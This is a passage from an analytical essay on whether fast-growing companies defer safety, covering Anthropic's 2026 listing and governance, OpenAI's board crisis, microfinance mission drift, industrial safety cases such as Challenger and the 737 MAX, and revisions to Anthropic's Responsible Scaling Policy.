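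If pressure from impatient shareholders makes companies less safe, this structure should help, because shareholders can't dismiss managers who give up sales for safety. They can still sell their shares. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, but each would still keep about $4 billion in shares, and a fall in the price would also reduce the amount they can give.

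A fast-growing company can still fall short of investors' expectations. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that this was not good growth, and estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4 percent. A company can therefore grow faster than almost any other business and still face the pressure that Caskey and Ozel linked to injuries.

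### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, set up to keep the company to its mission. The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust would gain the power to elect a majority of the board "over time".

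Anthropic kept that promise. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. This supports the deferral claim, because Anthropic gave up some control as promised after it had grown enormously. The promise resembled the Save More Tomorrow pension plan, because the company committed itself before it had to give up any control.

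The trust's majority has been weaker in practice. One of the four directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, so during that time the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

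Since the listing, the board's nominating committee has also been able to contest decisions about one of the trust's four seats. If the trust wants to fill that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. Stock exchange rules normally require its members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board, as KSL explains in *Who controls powerful AI?*.

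The trust can therefore choose three directors freely, and the founders can choose three. The employees decide the last seat if the committee objects. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might take the trust's side, since many joined because of the company's mission, but a delay that lowered the share price would cost many of them money.

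Critics have also asked whether investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. But loops found no clause in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust's own agreement. That agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check how secure the trust was.

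Even when nobody overrules the trust, its power is limited. The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. To stop a release, the trustees would probably have to act through the directors they elect. The charter before the listing gave them time to do this by requiring Anthropic to warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

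The trustees oversee the company less closely than a private equity owner would. The four in office when the company listed were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They have no money at stake, which removes one reason to ignore a danger, but they also have no managers reporting safety data to them each week. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

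### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose as well as profit. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, the company says it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

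Public benefit corporation status protects directors who choose safety over profit, because investors have less ground to sue them, but it doesn't require that choice. A board could delay a dangerous model or release it, and in either case argue that it had balanced the interests it must consider. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce this balancing duty, but not the other people whose interests the directors must consider.

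Anthropic told investors in its filing that it might not maximize profits. But Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as describing a business that will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI.

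Lawyers discourage promises in a prospectus, so mild language about safety is weak evidence of what Anthropic intends. The condition about rivals matters more, because Anthropic was more established in October 2026 than ever, and by this account its most demanding form of restraint still depended on what other companies did.

### Computing commitments as a pressure

AI companies order computing power years before they need it. According to Zinner, Anthropic's contractual commitments came to roughly $900 billion in the final prospectus, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz had put them at roughly $800 billion in October. About $70.7 billion, or nearly $1.4 billion a week, falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, whether or not the company has a new model to sell.

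At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in about $67 billion in revenue in a year, slightly less than the payments due. But the company had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these sums would cover payments at the current rate for three and a half years, even without revenue. After the listing, a lack of money would therefore be a poor reason for Anthropic to skip a safety test in 2027.

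The longer-term pressure is greater. Even if Anthropic spent all of that cash on its commitments, it would still need about $650 billion, mostly from customers it doesn't yet have. A short delay to one model would make little difference to that total, but a slowdown of several years would leave the company paying for computing power it could not use to earn money. Commitments on this scale therefore give it a financial reason to keep growing. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by selling unused capacity or negotiating later deliveries, but an industry-wide slowdown would probably leave few buyers.

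Suppliers are also investors and in some cases lenders. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers it debt to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google owns 13.4 percent of the company and has promised further financing under certain conditions. Neither supplier can outvote the founders, because the suppliers' shares carry no general vote. But suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner adds that having these rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Critics expected backers to control AI companies, and any such control over Anthropic would therefore come through contracts rather than votes.

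### OpenAI's failed removal of its chief executive

OpenAI has already tried a structure meant to put its mission above profit. Its nonprofit board could legally dismiss the chief executive, and on November 17, 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*.

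An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. The episode is good evidence that a board can be unable to use a power it legally has, though it is a poor test of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous release and explained why. Growth had probably made the power harder to use, since a successful company has more employees with valuable shares and more investors with something to lose. Anthropic's arrangement gives employees a formal vote on one director, but it would not stop them from threatening to leave.

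In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general, so it can't quietly drop them, which makes them a stronger commitment than a policy the company can rewrite alone.

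One observer told Fortune in June 2026 that if the structure got in the way of a listing at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Investors could then influence control of the company before buying any shares.

### What the structures protect

Defenders see these arrangements as protection from investors. Founders and nonprofit directors can turn down revenue if impatient shareholders can't remove them. The buyout study also gives some reason to think that a longer horizon improves safety. Anthropic also planned for its founders' departure. Once their special share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to take over the company quickly.

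Critics say the same arrangements protect the people in charge from everyone else. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. At OpenAI, many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, said of them: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem by keeping the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board.

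The injury studies support the critics on one point. Scrutiny from journalists and regulators made listed companies safer, and removing pressure from shareholders does not provide that scrutiny. Anthropic's listing may well bring more of it, but outsiders are least able to judge the risks that matter most. Judging those risks therefore falls more to the people inside the company who can see them, and it is not always clear which of them makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. Frazier found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board make that decision.

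## Mission drift and safety in organizations that grew

The trusts and committees at Anthropic and OpenAI are too new to show whether they can hold a fast-growing company to its purpose. Microfinance, which makes very small loans to people ordinary banks turn away, has a longer record. Many microfinance lenders started as charities and later argued, much as AI companies do, that they could do more good if they grew commercially. Critics feared mission drift, an organization's gradual movement away from its original purpose.

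### The case for profit in lending to the poor

Microfinance began in the 1970s with money from donors. In 1992 the Bolivian charity PRODEM turned its lending business into a bank, BancoSol, to raise money from investors. More than 200 other lenders have since become banks, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

The Mexican lender Compartamos became the most controversial example. In its ten years as a nonprofit, it received $4.3 million from development agencies and private donors, and by 2000 it had 60,000 borrowers. *What would Leland Stanford do* (2007) recounts that the nonprofit and other investors then set up a for-profit company to pay for faster growth. Compartamos had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006. In April 2007 its owners sold 30 percent of the bank on the stock market. Investors applied for 13 times as many shares as were on offer, according to CGAP, a microfinance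 body that had given Compartamos some of its early grants.

The original investors made about $450 million, while poor borrowers paid annual interest of at least 79 percent according to the Star Tribune, and 100 percent according to Lewis (2008). The bank's founders, Danel and Labarthe, defended themselves in an open letter, *A Letter to Our Peers*, writing that they were setting out their beliefs "so that we can be held accountable to them". They said that the mission had not changed, and that a for-profit bank could reach many more poor people, far sooner, than a charity could.

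They were right about the number of borrowers, which grew tenfold in six years. The dispute was over how much good each loan still did at that price and who received the gains from growth.

### Loan size as a measure of drift

Researchers rarely know how poor a lender's clients are, so most use the average loan size as a substitute, often divided by national income per head. Poor people tend to take smaller loans, so a rising average suggests the lender has moved to wealthier clients.

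Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, explain why a rising average loan size can be a misleading sign of mission drift. A lender may offer larger loans to clients who have repaid earlier ones, or add better-off clients whose business pays for loans to the poor. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor borrowers who owe $100 each and adds 200 shopkeepers who owe $1,000 each. Its average loan rises from $100 to $250, although every poor borrower still has a loan. Armendáriz and Szafarz would call this drift only if the shopkeepers crowded out the poor, which can't be determined from the average.

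The average also leaves out interest rates. Among the world's ten largest microfinance lenders in 2007, the four that named poverty reduction as their main mission charged about 17 percent interest, and the other six charged about 28 percent. A lender could keep making small loans to poor clients while taking much more of their income.

### What thousands of lenders show

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, examined 379 lenders in 74 countries, using figures that rating agencies had collected for 1998 to 2008. They start from how a bank makes money. Leaving out deposits and the risk of default, a lender's profit per client is its interest margin times the average loan, minus the cost of serving the client. Rearranged, this gives

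average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) ÷ interest margin

A lender with a 20 percent margin that spends $30 on each client and wants a profit of $10 needs an average loan of $200. If growth lowers its cost to $20 while its investors raise the profit target to $15, it needs an average loan of only $175. So commercial lenders can serve poorer people than before if their costs per client fall by more than their investors' profit targets rise.

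The data fit this account. Lenders that made more profit per client, or spent more on each client, made larger loans, and the effect of cost was about one and a half times that of profit. Across the industry, the two effects roughly canceled out. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones, even though average income in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Lenders also did not move toward cities or toward individual loans, which usually go to better-off clients than group loans do. They did report a weaker preference for lending to women.

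Other evidence points toward drift. Among 2,679 lenders in 123 countries between 1999 and 2013, for-profit lenders' loans grew faster relative to national income than nonprofits' loans did. At that pace, a typical for-profit lender's loans would be 1.57 times the size of a nonprofit's after 15 years. This figure is a projection, because the average lender appears in the data for less than six years. The difference in growth was also only just significant (p = 0.05).

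The drift was stronger in fragile states, where governments fail to provide most people with basics like security and the rule of law. In 2013, the average commercial loan was 1.88 times the average annual income in the 20 most fragile countries and 0.74 times in the 20 least fragile. When courts and police don't work, poor clients cost much more to serve than wealthy ones, so a lender that needs profits has more reason to stop serving them. Drift therefore depends partly on how much more it costs to pursue the mission than to abandon it, and governments can change that difference. A law that required every AI developer to run the same safety tests would reduce what a careful company loses by running them.

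The two findings are compatible. Mersland and Strøm looked at the whole industry, where the average loan size can stay flat if for-profit lenders move toward wealthier clients while others make smaller loans. Their data are probably more reliable, because the larger data set relies on lenders' own reports. Reichert combined 274 findings from 61 studies and found that whether researchers detect a conflict between financial and social goals depends partly on their database and method.

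*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) gives a clearer view because it follows the same 66 lenders before and after they changed from nonprofits into companies with shareholders. The change lowered interest rates by 3.9 percentage points, which helped borrowers, but the average loan rose from $566 to $1,368. Roy Mersland, who worked on both studies, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the lenders might have moved to wealthier customers, or might have used their better funding to give the same customers loans that suited them better. He also said the new banks often could not serve people without documents such as tax cards or marriage certificates, so at least some poor clients probably lost out.

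These lenders usually began to change their business three to five years before they became companies. If AI companies do the same, comparing their conduct just before and just after a stock market listing would miss much of the effect.

The deferral claim also assumes that growth produces a surplus that a company can spend on its mission. *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, which covers 2,102 lenders from 2002 to 2016, found that commercial lenders reached the scale they had promised, with more borrowers than nonprofits, but were not significantly more profitable. They therefore had no significant extra profit to spend on serving less lucrative clients. There was also weak evidence that they made larger loans.

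### How targets displace a mission

Greed is one explanation for mission drift. An article in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* proposes another, which applies even if everyone at a lender remains sincere about its mission. The article appeared after a crisis in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where lenders had expanded aggressively and left many clients with more debt than they could repay.

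In a small lender, managers know their staff personally and can see who treats clients with respect. A lender with thousands of employees needs figures it can compare across branches every week. It can easily count loans recovered and new clients, but establishing whether a client has become less poor takes far longer, and the right measure varies from place to place. So the lender pays and promotes people on financial results, and the mission becomes something senior managers talk about. Growth also seems to serve the mission, since more clients means more good done, and profit pays for growth. Managers can come to believe that if they meet the financial targets, the social benefit will follow.

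The article offers no data, but its argument is plausible for AI companies. Companies see revenue and user numbers daily, while evidence that a model is safe takes longer to collect and is harder to interpret. A board that meets a few times a year can protect a mission in major decisions and still have little effect on what managers reward each week.

In Cambodia, the average microfinance loan grew from $409 in 2006 to $4,578 in 2023, or from 67 to 188 percent of the country's annual output per head. These figures come from CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025). CAO is the internal watchdog of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private investment arm, which had invested in six Cambodian lenders. It investigated a complaint on behalf of 18 borrowers and found harm that included lost land and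 too little food. CAO did not judge the whole sector, and it credits microfinance with raising many poor households' living standards. But larger loans can evidently mean that poor clients are deeper in debt, as well as that lenders have moved to richer clients.

CAO also found that the IFC knew about the risks but considered harm to borrowers outside the scope of its environmental and social policies. In June 2026 the IFC's board rejected the finding that the IFC had broken those policies, and the head of CAO announced her resignation, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which has long criticized the IFC over these loans. CAO was independent enough to investigate and publish its findings, but it reported to the board, which had the power to reject them.

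### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Microfinance has enough lenders for researchers to compare them statistically. Disasters at large organizations are rarer, so most of what we know about them comes from case histories. An organization usually becomes a case history because official investigators opened its files after a disaster, or because executives and business schools like to tell the story of its success.

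Suppose 200 organizations work under heavy schedule pressure and four of them have a disaster. Someone who studies those four will find schedule pressure in all of them, although 98 percent of the organizations under pressure had no disaster. To learn how much pressure raises the risk, we would need equally good records of the other 196 and of organizations under no pressure, but nobody has investigated them. A case history can still show in detail how safety gets worse or better, and a single case can refute the idea that established organizations always put safety first. The space shuttle Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX, Alcoa and Volvo are among the most famous cases, so they are probably less typical than most.

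### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging these rings.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA kept launching the space shuttle and found that the same sequence kept repeating. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew, and when it came back safely, the flight became evidence for the next review. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance because people came to treat violations of their own original standard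 as normal.

That standard allowed no damage to the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them, and blamed flaws in the putty that shielded it. When erosion appeared again in 1984, they estimated how deep it could get, and tests showed that a ring with a cut slightly deeper than that would still seal. From then on, NASA accepted some erosion. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to that time, gas got past the first ring in two joints. NASA accepted this too, because the second ring was a backup. A few months later, engineers discovered that gas had burned through a first ring and begun to erode the backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight up to and including Challenger's last.

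The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong", he wrote, and engineers could not infer safety from it. The shuttle's 24 safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If a flaw destroys the shuttle on one flight in 20, there is still a 29 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

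On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them, and the engineers could not prove that cold had let gas past the booster's sealing rings, because gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and Challenger took off at 36°F. NASA had effectively required the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe, when the usual rule was to show that it was safe.

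The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster stressed poor communication and schedule pressure. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and hoped to fly 24 a year by 1990. Vaughan accepted that the pressure was real but did not think managers had knowingly risked lives. In Vaughan's account, they followed rules that had gradually come to permit O-ring damage. Experiments on whether individuals slide into misconduct gave mixed results, but organizations, unlike individuals, keep paperwork that carries each accepted exception into the next decision.

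The Challenger accident is better evidence of how past success affects safety than of how wealth does. NASA was famous and long established, but it had much less money than during the Moon landings. It had declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after only four test flights. The reforms that followed the accident did not last. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from falling insulating foam, another problem it had come to accept over many safe flights.

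### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing had plenty of money when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months, and its Democratic majority published the findings in September 2020.

In late 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. Boeing responded by updating the 737, a design from the 1960s, because a new aircraft would have taken much longer. It told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the new version, and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed it.

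The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. According to the committee, the promise about training gave Boeing a reason to play down the new software to regulators and airlines. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the regulator and continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

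In a 2016 survey of Boeing staff who checked aircraft on the regulator's behalf, 39 percent reported undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running, and its revenue that year passed $100 billion for the first time.

Boeing was not solely to blame for the first crash, since Indonesian investigators found that maintenance and crew errors also contributed. Flying had also become far safer over the decades in which Boeing grew, under rules that bound every manufacturer. But Boeing could have afforded a second sensor and simulator training, and it left them out to protect a delivery schedule and a sales promise.

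Defenders of the deferral claim could reply that Boeing cut corners because Airbus had got ahead, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for a company without a lead. That is a fair reading, but it makes being established less reassuring, because Boeing had led its industry for decades and still rushed after one announcement by a rival.

### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminum producer Alcoa in 1987. In *The Power of Habit* (2012), the journalist Charles Duhigg writes that O'Neill told investors at their first meeting that his priority was worker safety and his goal was zero injuries. One investor left the room and told clients to sell their Alcoa shares.

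Whenever a worker got hurt, the head of that business unit had to inform O'Neill within 24 hours and present a plan to prevent a repeat. To meet this deadline, unit heads had to build quick lines of communication to the factory floor. O'Neill promoted managers who embraced the system, and fired a senior executive whose plant in Mexico had not reported that fumes had made workers ill. Injuries that kept a worker off the job for a day or more fell from 1.86 a year per hundred workers to 0.2 by 2000.

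It is hard to say how much Alcoa gave up for safety. It slowed some work, for example by setting a speed limit for forklifts, and its managers spent a good deal of time on the program. But its annual profit grew fivefold under O'Neill, and Duhigg believes the attention to safety helped by exposing faulty equipment and wasteful routines. If he is right, much of the program paid for itself, whereas the deferral claim is about measures that don't. The profit figure is weak evidence either way, since Alcoa also bought competitors in those years.

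Alcoa changed because the person in charge, O'Neill, made safety a figure that managers had to answer for every day, not because of the company's size. When he arrived, Alcoa was almost a century old, was already one of the world's largest aluminum producers, and already had fewer injuries than the average American company. It could have afforded his program decades earlier. At the microfinance lenders, by contrast, only the financial targets were that immediate. O'Neill could make managers answer for safety this way because injuries, unlike the worst risks from AI, are easy to count.

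Alcoa took less care with its neighbors than with its workers. In 2003 it settled a federal claim that it had overhauled a power plant in Rockdale, Texas, in the 1980s without installing the pollution controls the law required. The plant had run without those controls throughout O'Neill's time as chief executive.

### Volvo's open patent

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which crosses both the chest and the lap. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin had designed it, and the company let every other manufacturer use the patent for free. Volvo estimates that the invention has saved more than a million lives across all makes of car.

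Volvo gave up license fees and the chance to be the only company with the best belt. Nobody knows how much that was worth, but it was probably not much at first, because few carmakers were eager to install belts and many drivers disliked them. In return, Volvo gained a reputation for safety that has helped it sell cars ever since.

Volvo influenced other carmakers with its seat belt even though it was a small company by world standards. General Motors was building millions of cars a year at the time. This supports the part of Amodei's "race to the top" that says a company can influence an industry by example, but it counts against the idea that the company has to be at the frontier first. Volvo's rivals could copy the belt cheaply, and the design worked just as well in their cars.

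Volvo supplied an example, a design and good evidence for seat belts, but it took laws to make them universal. In 1967 the company published an analysis of 28,000 accidents in Sweden that showed how well the belts protected people. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from 1968, and in 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became the first place to make drivers and passengers wear seat belts.

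When an AI company delays a model, it keeps its main product off the market while a rival sells a similar one. Neither Alcoa nor Volvo had to make that sacrifice. Boeing faced a much more similar choice and did not slow down.

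## How AI companies' written safety commitments have changed

AI companies date their safety commitments and usually publish the revisions, so we can compare the wording with each company's size at the time. A revision weakens a commitment if the company may now do something it had ruled out, or no longer has to do something it had promised. It strengthens the commitment if it adds a duty or gives someone outside management more power. If the company could do the same things before and after, the revision is only a clarification.

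### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023, when its revenue was running at roughly $100 million a year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, if their capabilities grew faster than it could build the required safeguards. Anthropic described this promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling* as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

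Some employees treated the promise as firm. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

Anthropic postponed the hardest part, defining ASL-4 and higher levels, because definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. This gave the postponed work a trigger, which most versions of the deferral claim lack, but Anthropic could still remove the trigger by revising the policy.

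The first version also had a narrow escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organization GovAI. The example in the policy was a situation where a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely, and AI could help prevent it.

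### Revisions on the way to ASL-3

By October 2024, when Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, its revenue was approaching $1 billion a year. The company had reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in effective computing power.

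Anthropic judged that these lapses had created little risk, and it changed both its rules and its practices. It required tests every six months instead of every three and removed the specific margin. Its reasons were sensible, since rushed tests are often poor and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But its revenue had grown almost tenfold in a year, so it could perhaps have hired more testers instead.

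Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause from emergencies to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

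Other changes made the policy stronger. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, began requiring reports on capabilities and safeguards, and sought more criticism from outside experts.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before reaching it, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

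Still, the if-then commitment had worked at ASL-3. Anthropic had made it somewhat easier to meet, but kept it when it came due. The company was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold, but it introduced the safeguards anyway, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. It says the cost was reasonable.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

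As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this language in February 2026, when its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

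The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that even the most powerful states can't steal their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, have AI check the logs for threats, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

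In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had known in 2023 that one company might not be able to achieve some later safeguards alone. It had hoped that by the time its models needed those safeguards, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help.

This failed partly because the dangers were unclear even to Anthropic. Its models began passing most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. American politics had also turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and the later safeguards looked unachievable for a single company. The research organization RAND had judged the highest of its security levels for model weights "currently not possible".

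Anthropic had expected to gain leverage while it waited, as the deferral claim predicts. Its revenue grew more than a hundredfold between the first version and the third, but governments and rivals did not then act together. Anthropic did have some influence with the first version, which it published when it was still small. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea.

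Version 3.0 contains a promise much like the deferral claim. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this for a team with a large lead. But Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead, and the delay ends once it no longer believes it does. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month, the promise would delay development and release by a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all.

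Anthropic also promised that if all competitors with comparable models can make strong safety arguments, it will match their overall level of safety and delay its own models until it does. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay its models.

In return for these looser terms, the company agreed to new disclosure requirements. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why the benefits justify the dangers. If the company's argument for proceeding relies heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals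 that it grades itself on but does not have to meet.

### Karnofsky's defense and its critics

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023, before working at Anthropic, he had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and help build agreement about the risks.

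Karnofsky thinks the old policy achieved the first aim at ASL-3. Preventing jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky thinks the policy failed at ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years. He did not think a pause would help if rivals carried on. Staff could therefore either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that Anthropic would not reach the threshold soon. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit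 that it had crossed the threshold, because doing so could force a long pause.

Karnofsky's general aim is to get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". This is a sensible way to choose among safeguards, but growth raises the opportunity cost of safety, as higher prices did in the metal mines. A delay that was worth its cost in 2023 could therefore no longer be worth it in 2026, unless the danger had grown as fast as the revenue.

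Karnofsky says he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year because the old policy was badly designed. He does not attribute it to growth, higher risk from current models or recent disappointment about regulation.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that no other leading company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They also think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down the risk its own models added.

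They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a promise. Other companies may also copy the looser policy without adopting the new reports. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. Now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

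Williams and Freund also suggest firm promises Anthropic could have made, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing especially capable models. Neither would require Anthropic to pause while its rivals continued. The problem of acting alone is therefore a much better explanation for the lack of a promise to pause than for the lack of these commitments.

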